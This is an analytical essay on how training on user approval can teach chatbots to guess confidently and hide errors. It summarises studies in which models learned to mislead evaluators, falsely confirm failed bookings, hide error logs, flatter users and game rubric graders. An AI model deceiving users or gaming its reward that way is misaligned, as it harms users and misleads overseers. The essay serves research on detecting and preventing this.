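Search engines are a tougher comparison than unaided guesses. In the Oxford trial, people using chatbots did no better than people using whatever they normally used at home. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a similar comparison for politics, with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines, researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. Chatbots increased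 belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones by almost exactly as much as search engines did. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

This is good evidence against the fear that people who can't check a chatbot's political answers will end up misinformed. The chatbots probably made some mistakes, but not enough to leave people worse informed on average than the pages they would otherwise have read. The result may not extend to obscure questions. Claims about vaccines and climate change are among the most widely discussed on the internet, but only a handful of reliable sources may cover an unusual clause in a tenancy agreement.

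In medicine, a chatbot's advantage over a clinician depends partly on the skill required. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. On objective measures of clinical competence, the experts scored on average 37 points higher, and the trainees 27 points higher, than Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the models built specifically for medicine. But the best models were rated higher than the experts for the rigour of their diagnoses (3.14 against 2.54) and the appropriateness of their treatments (3.48 against 2.96). The experts were better at interviewing. Poor interviewing matters more to lay users, who may not know which symptoms to mention, than to doctors who can supply a complete history.

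People who can't see a doctor may not find the right answer by searching for themselves instead of asking a chatbot. Across all four groups in the Oxford trial, only 43% of responses identified the right level of care. Participants tended to underestimate how urgently the patient needed help, whether or not they used a chatbot.

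## What ratings teach a model when users cannot spot errors

A person who accepts a wrong answer about their medicine may also click thumbs-up on it. Developers use such ratings in training, so an error that one user misses can affect the answers that other people get later.

Suppose a chatbot doesn't know the answer to a question and can either admit this or guess. Users approve of a careful "I am not sure" 60% of the time. A confident guess is right half the time. Users approve of it 80% of the time if it is right or if they miss the error, but only 10% of the time if they notice the error. With a detection rate of d, the expected approval of a guess is

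0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × [(1 − d) × 0.8 + d × 0.1] = 0.8 − 0.35d

Guessing scores 48.5% when users catch nine in ten errors and 73% when they catch one in five, compared with 60% for admitting uncertainty. Guessing scores higher than admitting uncertainty whenever d, the share of errors users catch, is below about 0.57.

A chatbot that could recognise which topics its users judge badly would earn the most approval by guessing on those and being careful on the rest. But training might instead produce one habit for all topics. If a share h of the ratings comes from topics where users catch one error in five, and the rest from topics where they catch nine in ten, guessing everywhere earns

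0.73h + 0.485(1 − h)

This exceeds 0.6 once h is above about 47%. The chatbot then also guesses on topics where users can spot errors and dislike them, because of its ratings on the other topics.

A chatbot that behaves the same way on every topic can also protect lay users. Health, law and business together made up about a fifth of Copilot conversations. If a fifth of ratings came from hard-to-check topics, guessing everywhere would earn 53%, so such a chatbot would learn to be careful even on topics where guessing gets better ratings.

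These numbers are invented, and the 47% threshold depends heavily on how often people approve of "I am not sure". If they approved of it 55% of the time instead of 60%, guessing would earn more approval overall once hard-to-check topics supplied 27% of ratings. At 50% approval, those topics would need to supply only 6%.

Ratings also do little to reward accuracy where users miss most errors. If a is the share of guesses that are right and d is the share of errors that users catch, approval is 0.8 − 0.7(1 − a)d. Raising accuracy by ten percentage points adds 6.3 points of approval where users catch nine errors in ten, but 1.4 points where they catch one in five. A friendlier tone could easily add more than that. Making errors harder to notice would also raise approval. At 50% accuracy, cutting d from 0.9 to 0.2 adds as much approval as raising accuracy to 89% would with d still at 0.9.

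Training can turn a small difference in approval into something a model does almost every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a preference model. A simple stand-in for RLHF is to draw several answers from a model and keep the one the preference model scores highest. Suppose a chatbot guesses in 20% of its answers, and the preference model scores every guess slightly above every careful answer. The highest-scoring of four answers will be a guess 59% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 16 will be a guess 97% of the time. The size of the gap in scores doesn't matter, because the selection depends only on which answer scores highest.

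### Raters who see only part of what matters

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general account of what happens when raters don't see everything that matters. A rater compares two things an AI system has done, forms a belief about what happened in each case from the part they can see, and tends to pick the one that seems better. Let G be how good an outcome really is for the rater, and G_obs how good they expect it to be given what they saw. The probability that they pick outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

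1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × [G_obs(1) − G_obs(2)]))

where a larger β means that the rater more reliably picks whichever looks better. With enough comparisons, standard training favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs. In other words, it optimises how good the work looks.

The rater overestimates an outcome when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to the behaviour that would really be best:

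- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the system's work by more on average, and the work looks better.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the work by less on average, but the work is actually worse.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if training settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that the truly best behaviour doesn't also look best. On average, G_obs equals G plus the overestimation minus the underestimation. The behaviour that training picks has a higher G_obs than the best behaviour but a lower G, so its G_obs minus G must be larger. It must therefore involve more overestimation or less underestimation than the best behaviour.

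One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 10 points to the user, a failure they know about −2, and a hidden failure −5, because they discover it later at a worse moment. Showing errors is then worth 4 points on average, and hiding them 2.5. But a user who sees a blank log might think there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. This user values a blank log at −0.5, so hiding errors looks worth 4.75 points on average, and showing them 4. Training on this user's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. Showing errors would look better only if the user put the chance of a hidden failure above 40%.

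Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. Explaining it for the whole hour would give the advisor a more accurate picture but leave no time for planning. Similarly, a chatbot might bury a correct two-line answer under a page of reasoning so that nobody thinks it careless.

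A lay user who asks about ramipril and potassium can read every word of the answer, but the model still applies if we treat the answer's truth as the part the user can't see. Lang and colleagues also give a more literal case, in which the user rates an answer that ChatGPT based on web pages the user never saw.

A rater who knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly would give correct ratings on average even without seeing everything, because they would know how often a blank log meant a hidden failure. Lay users rarely know a chatbot this well. Even a developer who knows exactly what raters believe can't always work out what they want from their ratings, because people with different goals may give identical ratings when their goals differ about something they can't see.

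The proof concerns what training would favour with unlimited comparisons, and it doesn't estimate how often a real chatbot ends up with either failure.

### Training models on approval

Two experiments from 2024 tested what models learn from approval, using small models that are now long out of date.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. They tried two preference models for this task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. They also trained a programming model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, and rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated human raters, who in a pilot study had mostly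 checked programs with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and ten students who knew the programming language Python, to judge the model's work from before and after training. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups approved more of the work from after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although its accuracy had barely changed. The table shows how often they spotted wrong answers.

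| Task and source of reward | Detection rate before training | Detection rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

The drop doesn't seem to come from evaluators making less effort. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the later programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one of the reading tasks, the model invented economic statistics about academic publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

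*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats these results as a real-world demonstration that a flawed reward can push a model into a more harmful style of behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, are much more sceptical. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions no longer had enough text to settle the answer. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the preference model, which was never given the passage, had no way to reward correct answers. When they reran the training with the original code, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of the questions.

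They then gave the full passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. They retrained only the Chatbot Arena version and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that the text had been cut less severely, leaving about a third of the problem descriptions incomplete, but they didn't retrain that model. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback, but they dispute what the experiment shows about ordinary training with paid raters.

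The criticism is convincing on that point, because a developer would normally make sure that paid raters and the model had the text. The experiment may be more relevant to lay users. Like a preference model that has never seen the passage, a lay user rating an answer about ramipril can judge only how convincing the answer is. The human results still show that arguments trained in this way can mislead people who have the passage.

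The comparison is imperfect because the model in the experiment also lacked the passage, whereas a chatbot often has the knowledge to answer correctly. A closer test would give the model the whole passage and show the preference model only the argument. Neither team ran this test. In it, the model might learn to answer correctly because true answers are easier to argue for, or to argue well for either answer.

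In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the chatbot tried to book something, such as a flight, with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. In an example of deceptive inflation, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York. A real traveller would eventually discover the truth, but only after giving the rating.

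In another task, users told the chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to identify them from details about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. So training can teach a model to behave differently with different users if the conversation contains clues about how each will rate it. A question about ramipril that shows no knowledge of pharmacology could be such a clue.

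But Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour often carried over from one kind of task to another, which is closer to the single habit in the approval example. Which of the two a commercial chatbot would develop probably depends on how varied its training is and how easily it can tell users apart.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. When the researchers removed training conversations that another model had judged harmful, the chatbot stopped falsely confirming bookings but more often steered people away from making them. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), also learned harmful behaviour.

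The chatbot's only reward came from simulated users, and the researchers had set up some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real users would give them.

### Ratings from real users

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 563,612 Claude conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-ups. The share was higher for conversations with disempowerment potential, whether the risk was distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions.

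The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were well below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted against their own values or made value judgments that weren't really theirs. They stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, as one would expect if people can't mark down an error they haven't noticed. The contrast is partly a result of the method, though, because regret was one of the signs that someone had acted against their values, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

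Timing may also explain some of the gap in ratings. The share of thumbs-ups rose from about 74% in late 2024 to about 83% in the second half of 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, so they would have above-average ratings even if users were indifferent to disempowerment potential. The effect can't be larger than about four percentage points, because no month's average exceeded 79.8% by more than that. Comparing conversations only within the same month would remove this effect.

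The ratings also don't show what users would have thought of a more careful answer to the same question. Sharma and colleagues came closer to this with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They invented 360 conversations that could lead a chatbot to confirm a false belief, pass a moral judgment or make a decision for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model selected the best one from increasingly large sets of them. The share of disempowering answers among those selected hardly changed as the sets grew. It should have risen if the preference model favoured such answers, as the share of guesses does in the approval example, or fallen if it penalised them.

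The preference model's scores therefore didn't reflect the preference that the raw ratings suggest, but they didn't correct for it either. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten asks the chatbot to decide what they should do next. The preference model gave 0.838 to an answer that told them to stop and eat, and −0.139 to one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to them. Many people would probably also prefer the first answer. The test measured deference to the chatbot more than accuracy, and a preference model whose scores don't depend on deference could still give lower scores to answers with factual errors.

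### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how training on user ratings probably contributed to a worse version of GPT-4o, which it released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

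The update added a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, incorporated more recent data, and changed how ChatGPT used memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports a test of the update without the ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

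The checks before release had a similar weakness to the training. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it. Such a test is unlikely to reveal that people approve of answers they shouldn't, because their approval is the measure of success.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no release check for sycophancy, and it released the model because tests with users had gone well. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when such tests look good.

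The episode is less direct evidence about factual errors. Flattery is fairly easy to recognise, and OpenAI saw within days that something was wrong. A wrong answer about drug interactions, written as confidently as a right one, would be much harder to find by reading conversations, and user ratings might never reveal it.

### Four objections

Few people rate answers, but a small number of ratings can have a large effect if a developer trains on them. The approval example depends on the share of ratings that come from hard-to-check topics, regardless of how many conversations users rate overall. If these topics make up a fifth of conversations, users would have to rate them about three and a half times as often as other conversations for these topics to supply 47% of ratings.

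In the Claude data, software development's share of rated conversations fell over the year, while the six subjects with the most disempowerment potential all gained share. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have fewer coding failures to complain about as models improve. Anthropic points out that people tend to rate answers that stand out as very good or very bad. An ordinary-looking answer with a subtle error may therefore get few ratings.

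**Raters may be experts.** Developers often pay people to compare answers, and a pharmacist hired for this would notice mistakes that most users miss. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses as it can with a user.

But experts miss errors too, especially when they have little time. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had relevant experience and earned more for correct judgments, but they still missed 30–47% of the errors before the model's training. Their detection rates of 53–70% span the 57% at which guessing starts to win in the approval example. Wen and colleagues didn't vary how skilled their evaluators were, so their results don't show how much more a specialist would have caught. Hiring specialists in every subject people ask about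 would also be expensive.

**Users may want to defer.** Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide. This can be sensible for people who can't judge the answer. The lay user in the tax example, for instance, might prefer a clear instruction to a discussion of the options. Training that penalised every direct answer would make the chatbot less useful to such users.

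Wanting to defer explains why people like clear instructions, but it doesn't mean they want wrong ones. Researchers could test this by telling people afterwards which answers were wrong and asking them to rate the answers again. People who simply like being told what to do should lower their ratings of only the wrong answers. If they rated the wrong answers as highly as before, they would be valuing something other than accuracy, such as reassurance.

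**AI labs no longer train on ratings alone.** OpenAI also rewards answers for being correct, being safe and following its published guidelines. Sharma and colleagues say that developers often also use examples generated from written principles, though human feedback still plays a central role. Anthropic's preference model was neutral, which suggests that such measures can offset at least some of what raw ratings would teach.

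Whether they offset enough depends on their weight. Suppose a developer combines users' ratings with those of a checker who catches nine errors in ten on every topic and otherwise rates as users do. On topics where users catch one error in five, a guess earns 73% from users and 48.5% from the checker, while a careful answer earns 60% from both. If w is the checker's share of the total reward, guessing still wins whenever

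0.73(1 − w) + 0.485w > 0.6

This is true until w reaches about 53%, so the chatbot would still guess if a good checker had 40% of the weight. If the checker started with 60% and the developer then gave a new signal from users 20% of the total, the checker's share would fall to 48% and the chatbot would switch from careful answers to guesses. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, that the new signals had weakened its main reward, but it hasn't published the weights.

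The calculation also assumes that the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones. When a user asks why their landlord has stopped replying, an expert rater may have no better idea than the user.

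## Training signals that do not depend on the user's judgment

A checker that catches most errors can stop a chatbot from learning to guess, if the checker's scores have enough weight in training. Developers can get such scores from experts, computer programs or other models. They can also help users give better ratings.

### Criteria written by experts

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each one, and a language model marks each criterion as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a reward for training. A grading model, which marks 16 answers to each question against its list, takes the place of the preference model. In the simplest version, the score is

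(total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria)

Suppose the list for the ramipril question has three criteria. The answer should warn that the combination can raise blood potassium too much (weight 1), tell the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor first (0.7) and describe the symptoms of high potassium (0.3). An answer that meets the first two gets 85% of the available points. A friendly answer that only says the combination is fine gets none, no matter how much a lay user likes it.

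Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training. It scored 23.9% when trained with a grading model that marked each answer out of ten, and 34.8% when the grading model was also given the physicians' criteria. With criteria written by another model, the score was similar (35.9%) if that model had a reference answer and lower (32.0%) if it didn't. The test used the same kind of criteria as the training, so part of the gain may come from the model learning how to score well on them.

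Expert criteria supply knowledge that a lay user lacks, and the developer pays for the checking instead of leaving it to each user. The criteria can also catch some errors that later events would never reveal, such as the claim that tazobactam is a sedative.

Expert feedback may cost less than people expect. For *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 111 physicians judged 7,034 pairs of answers to real medical questions and revised the criteria that GPT-5.1 had drafted for each. The work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly $2 per question, but that is only about $24 an hour, far less than many doctors earn. Training on the drafts raised a small model's HealthBench score from 40.6% to 46.9%, and training on the revised criteria raised it to 51.0%.

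*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians who judged the same answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked information that the user could have supplied, but genuine medical uncertainty made no clear difference. More complete test conversations might therefore reduce the disagreement somewhat.

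HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, covers questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that it has 525 cases, each with its own criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 and a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinical work scored 59.0. OpenAI deliberately included a disproportionate number of difficult conversations. The physicians' low score suggests that one doctor's answer often omits things other doctors consider important, so a list of criteria may be a better training signal than one doctor's answer to imitate. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 answers and that their feedback becomes criteria for measuring progress. OpenAI doesn't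 say whether it also uses the criteria as a reward.

Even when experts write the criteria, a model usually does the grading, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the medical criteria that a weak grader had newly begun to mark as met and compared its decisions with those of three stronger models. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these decisions early in training and 65% by the end. A common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a better grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

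Some problems remained even with a better grader. When strong models compared answers without seeing the criteria, they preferred those from the model before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, probably because the lists of criteria mostly rewarded mentioning particular points and had few criteria for false statements. For the ramipril question, a list would also need to penalise wrong reassurance.

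Expert answer keys can be wrong too. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, but several of those answers had seemed wrong until the experts re-examined their solutions and found subtle errors. In each case, the model's answer matched the corrected solution. Training on the original key would have penalised these correct answers.

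Errors in an answer key become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a model answers 98% of questions correctly and 4% of the answers in the key are wrong. About 3.9% of the model's answers will be right but marked wrong, and 1.9% will be wrong and marked wrong. Two-thirds of the penalties will then fall on correct answers. Developers can find errors in the key by asking experts to recheck questions where a strong model disagrees with it, but this won't reveal errors that the model and the key share.

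### Checks a computer can run

For some questions, a program can grade the model's answer. It runs tests on code, verifies each step of a proof or compares the final result with a known answer. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a convincing tone doesn't raise it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that models rival the best humans on tasks that a program can verify but lag behind on tasks such as creative writing and designing experiments. GPT-6 Astra's score of 49 out of 50 fits this pattern, although it doesn't show how much automatic rewards contributed.

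A training reward is only as reliable as the check it is based on. Wen and colleagues trained a programming model that had to pass only two simple tests, and human evaluators missed more of its errors after the training than before.

Writing questions with checkable answers also takes work, even in physics. Chandra and colleagues needed questions with answers that were easy to verify, hard to guess and not yet published. One contributor asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical particle, turn into light inside a solid. The natural answer is a formula that can be written in many equivalent ways, so the team added specific values and asked for numbers. After the final runs, they still found two questions that did not specify some conventions.

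Few everyday questions have answers that a program can check. A developer could use "Do ramipril and potassium interact?" because a drug reference gives the answer. But a user may instead ask whether their 80-year-old mother, who has weak kidneys, should stop taking her tablets before she sees the doctor on Monday. A good reply might ask about her symptoms, give some advice and explain when to ring sooner, and no program can compare such a reply with a stored answer. Automatic checks therefore help when an answer is already settled but users lack the knowledge or time to check it. Known answers also let developers reward a model for stating its confidence accurately.

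### Helping raters find errors

Developers can also keep non-expert raters but help them judge. A critic model can point out flaws in an answer before the rater judges it, or two models can debate, each defending a different answer, and the rater decides which is right. The rater's verdict then serves as the training signal. Developers hope that raters will recognise flaws more easily once a model has pointed them out.

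Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people across five experiments. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another experiment resembled ordinary ratings, in which the user reads only the chatbot's side. A single copy argued for one statement, which might be the false one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

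The rise of 16 percentage points probably overstates how much debate helps. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of the gain may come from people who gave up a false belief and then guessed. The group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above chance. Combining several people's verdicts raised accuracy to 62.5% with a simple vote and 65.3% with a vote weighted by each person's confidence.

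An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had strong opinions. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, to 70.1%, while one-sided advice lowered it by 1.3%.

Critics may take less compute than full debates. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve programming or logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with its answer, and a weaker model act as judge. In three of five combinations, the critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. The judge's detection rate for wrong answers rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected hardly any more of the right ones. With the same rise, lay users who catch 20% of errors would catch about 30%, still far below the 57% at which guessing stopped being worthwhile in the approval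 example.

The critic made no difference in the other two combinations, where it recognised wrong answers no better than the judge did. Once the judge had the critic's assessment, it also checked less itself and tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. A lay rater could easily do the same. Most people cannot test an objection such as "Ramipril lowers aldosterone", but they can check "the leaflet in the box warns against potassium supplements" by reading the leaflet. Critics therefore help most when a check would take too long, and they help raters who lack the relevant knowledge only if those raters can follow the objection.

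Replacing the human rater with a cheap model is riskier. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. They also cite work in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

### Asking after the outcome

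A buyer who has just talked to a shopping chatbot can judge whether the conversation was pleasant, but not yet whether the television is any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that delays the rating until after the purchase. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. Another language model then simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have the 8K resolution the customer needed. The simulated customer says which of two chatbots served them better only after learning this outcome. Overstating a product's quality no longer improves the chatbot's rating, because the simulated outcome depends on the product and not on what the chatbot promised.

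Liang and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. They then had 200 people shop with one model or the other. The benefit score in the table is −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying something suitable at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
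|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the more honest one. The training involved only shopping, but it also improved the model's average score on a set of tests for false statements, from 0.44 to 0.50.

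Delayed feedback helps with answers that people can check only later, but it does little for answers they can never check. Participants who didn't buy a product learned nothing more about it, so they couldn't give the chatbot a lower rating for talking them out of a good purchase. Similarly, a patient who needlessly avoids a medicine on a chatbot's advice doesn't find out that the advice was wrong.

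Simulation is also easier for televisions than for medicine. A simulator can check a list of features to see whether a television has 8K resolution, but to simulate what happens to someone who takes ramipril with potassium, it has to account for the interaction between them. If the simulator makes the same mistake as the chatbot, the simulated patient stays well and training rewards the wrong answer. Asking real users a few weeks later would avoid this, but many wouldn't reply, and those who did might not know what had caused their symptoms.

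### Grading against written principles

A user who asks a chatbot whether their partner is manipulating them may never get a reliable answer, and neither an expert nor a program could give one from the user's account alone. A grader can still judge whether the chatbot claimed to know more than that account supports.

Anthropic used this approach when it trained newer versions of Claude on relationship guidance. A classifier had found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy was also more common when users pushed back (18%) than when they didn't (9%). Anthropic identified typical forms of pushback, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a flood of one-sided detail, and created invented conversations that included them. Claude wrote two replies in each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against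 the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave.

To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other areas of personal guidance. Anthropic cautions that it can't attribute the fall to the new training data, because many other things changed between the two versions. Training two copies of the same model, one with the new data and one without, would show whether the data caused the fall.

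Claude models also did the grading in both training and testing. If these graders share a flaw, such as scoring polite evasion as balance, the new model could learn to exploit it in training and the test wouldn't reveal it. Human ratings of a sample of the replies would help rule this out.

Grading against principles is better suited than the other methods here to questions with no settled answer, but it does much less to reduce factual errors. A principle such as "don't overstate what you know" can lead a model to hedge about ramipril, but a grader without information about the interaction can't identify "no problem" as a wrong answer.

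### Weighting ratings by detection rate

User ratings still contain information that other graders lack, such as whether an explanation made sense to the person who asked for it. Instead of discarding them, a developer could give them less weight on topics where users miss most errors. If d is the estimated detection rate for a topic, the reward could be

d × (users' rating) + (1 − d) × (checker's score)

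If the checker in the approval example catches nine errors in ten, a guess now earns 53% approval and a careful answer 60% on topics where users catch one error in five. Careful answers earn more approval than guesses at every value of d, as long as the estimate of d is right. If a fifth of ratings come from these hard-to-check topics and users catch nine errors in ten on the rest, the checker's weight averages only 24%. A single weight for all topics would have to exceed 53% to discourage guessing on the hard-to-check ones.

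Developers could estimate d by showing volunteers answers with planted errors and counting how many of the errors they notice. If volunteers notice 20 of 100, the true rate probably lies between 13% and 29%. That is precise enough here, because guessing is the better strategy only if the developer overestimates a true rate of 20% as 47% or more. But volunteers may read more carefully than they would at home, which would make the estimate too high.

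Existing ratings can be used for a rougher estimate of how many users notice which of two answers is better. Lyu and colleagues found that individual physicians preferred the same answer as the original user in 60–64% of pairs. If physicians are always right, and users choose the better answer when they notice it and choose at random otherwise, then 20–28% of users noticed. But physicians agreed with each other in only about 70% of pairs, so they aren't always right. If they also choose at random when they don't notice, the estimate for users rises to 32–44%. This estimate still assumes that every disagreement comes from missing a difference in quality, but some users may just prefer a shorter answer.

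An average can also hide differences between people. Suppose half of those who ask about medicines are pharmacists who catch 90% of errors, and half are lay users who catch 20%. The average is 55%, so ratings from both groups get a weight of 0.55. A chatbot that can recognise lay users by their wording would score 62% by guessing when it answers them, compared with 60% for answering carefully. Separate weights for the two groups would fix this only if the developer can tell the groups apart as well as the chatbot can.

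Sorting questions automatically may be difficult too. Borgohain and Mariathas used features such as answer length and the wording of the criteria to try to predict where physicians would disagree. Given one case with disagreement and one without, their best model using these features would pick the one with disagreement 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Errors that lay users miss may be easier to predict, but that can't be assumed.

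Detection rates also change during training. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, the rate fell from 59% to 35% as the model learned to argue more persuasively. A developer who kept using the old figure would give users' ratings a weight of 0.59, and a guess would earn 59.9%, almost as much as a careful answer. If the rate fell any further, guessing would earn more, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement during training.

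The developer can't estimate a detection rate for the question about the landlord's silence, because nobody can plant an error without knowing the right answer. The developer could still have a grader check whether the chatbot admitted that it couldn't know the landlord's reasons.

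## How a model should signal uncertainty to someone who cannot check

An admission of doubt helps a user only if it changes what they do next. Suppose someone can act on a chatbot's answer straight away or pay £40 for a second opinion that always catches an error, and acting on a wrong answer would cost them £400. If q is the probability that the answer is right, acting alone costs (1 − q) × £400 on average, which is less than £40 only when q is above 90%. With a second opinion costing c and a loss of L, the user should act alone only if

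q > 1 − c ÷ L

The word "probably" doesn't help a user decide whether to get a second opinion if the chatbot uses it for both a 70% and a 95% chance of being right. Suppose a wrong answer would cost the user £400, and a £40 second opinion would catch the error. At 70%, acting on the answer without one would cost £120 on average, so the user should pay for it. At 95%, it would cost £20, so they shouldn't. If the two cases are equally common, an answer marked "probably" has an 82.5% chance of being right, and the best policy is to pay £40 every time. A separate phrase for each case would cut the average cost to £30.

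If a model puts a warning on every answer, users can't use the warnings to tell which answers are wrong. Claude's warnings are more selective and were more common in guidance conversations with very high stakes. But warnings that track the stakes (L) don't show users how reliable an answer is (q).

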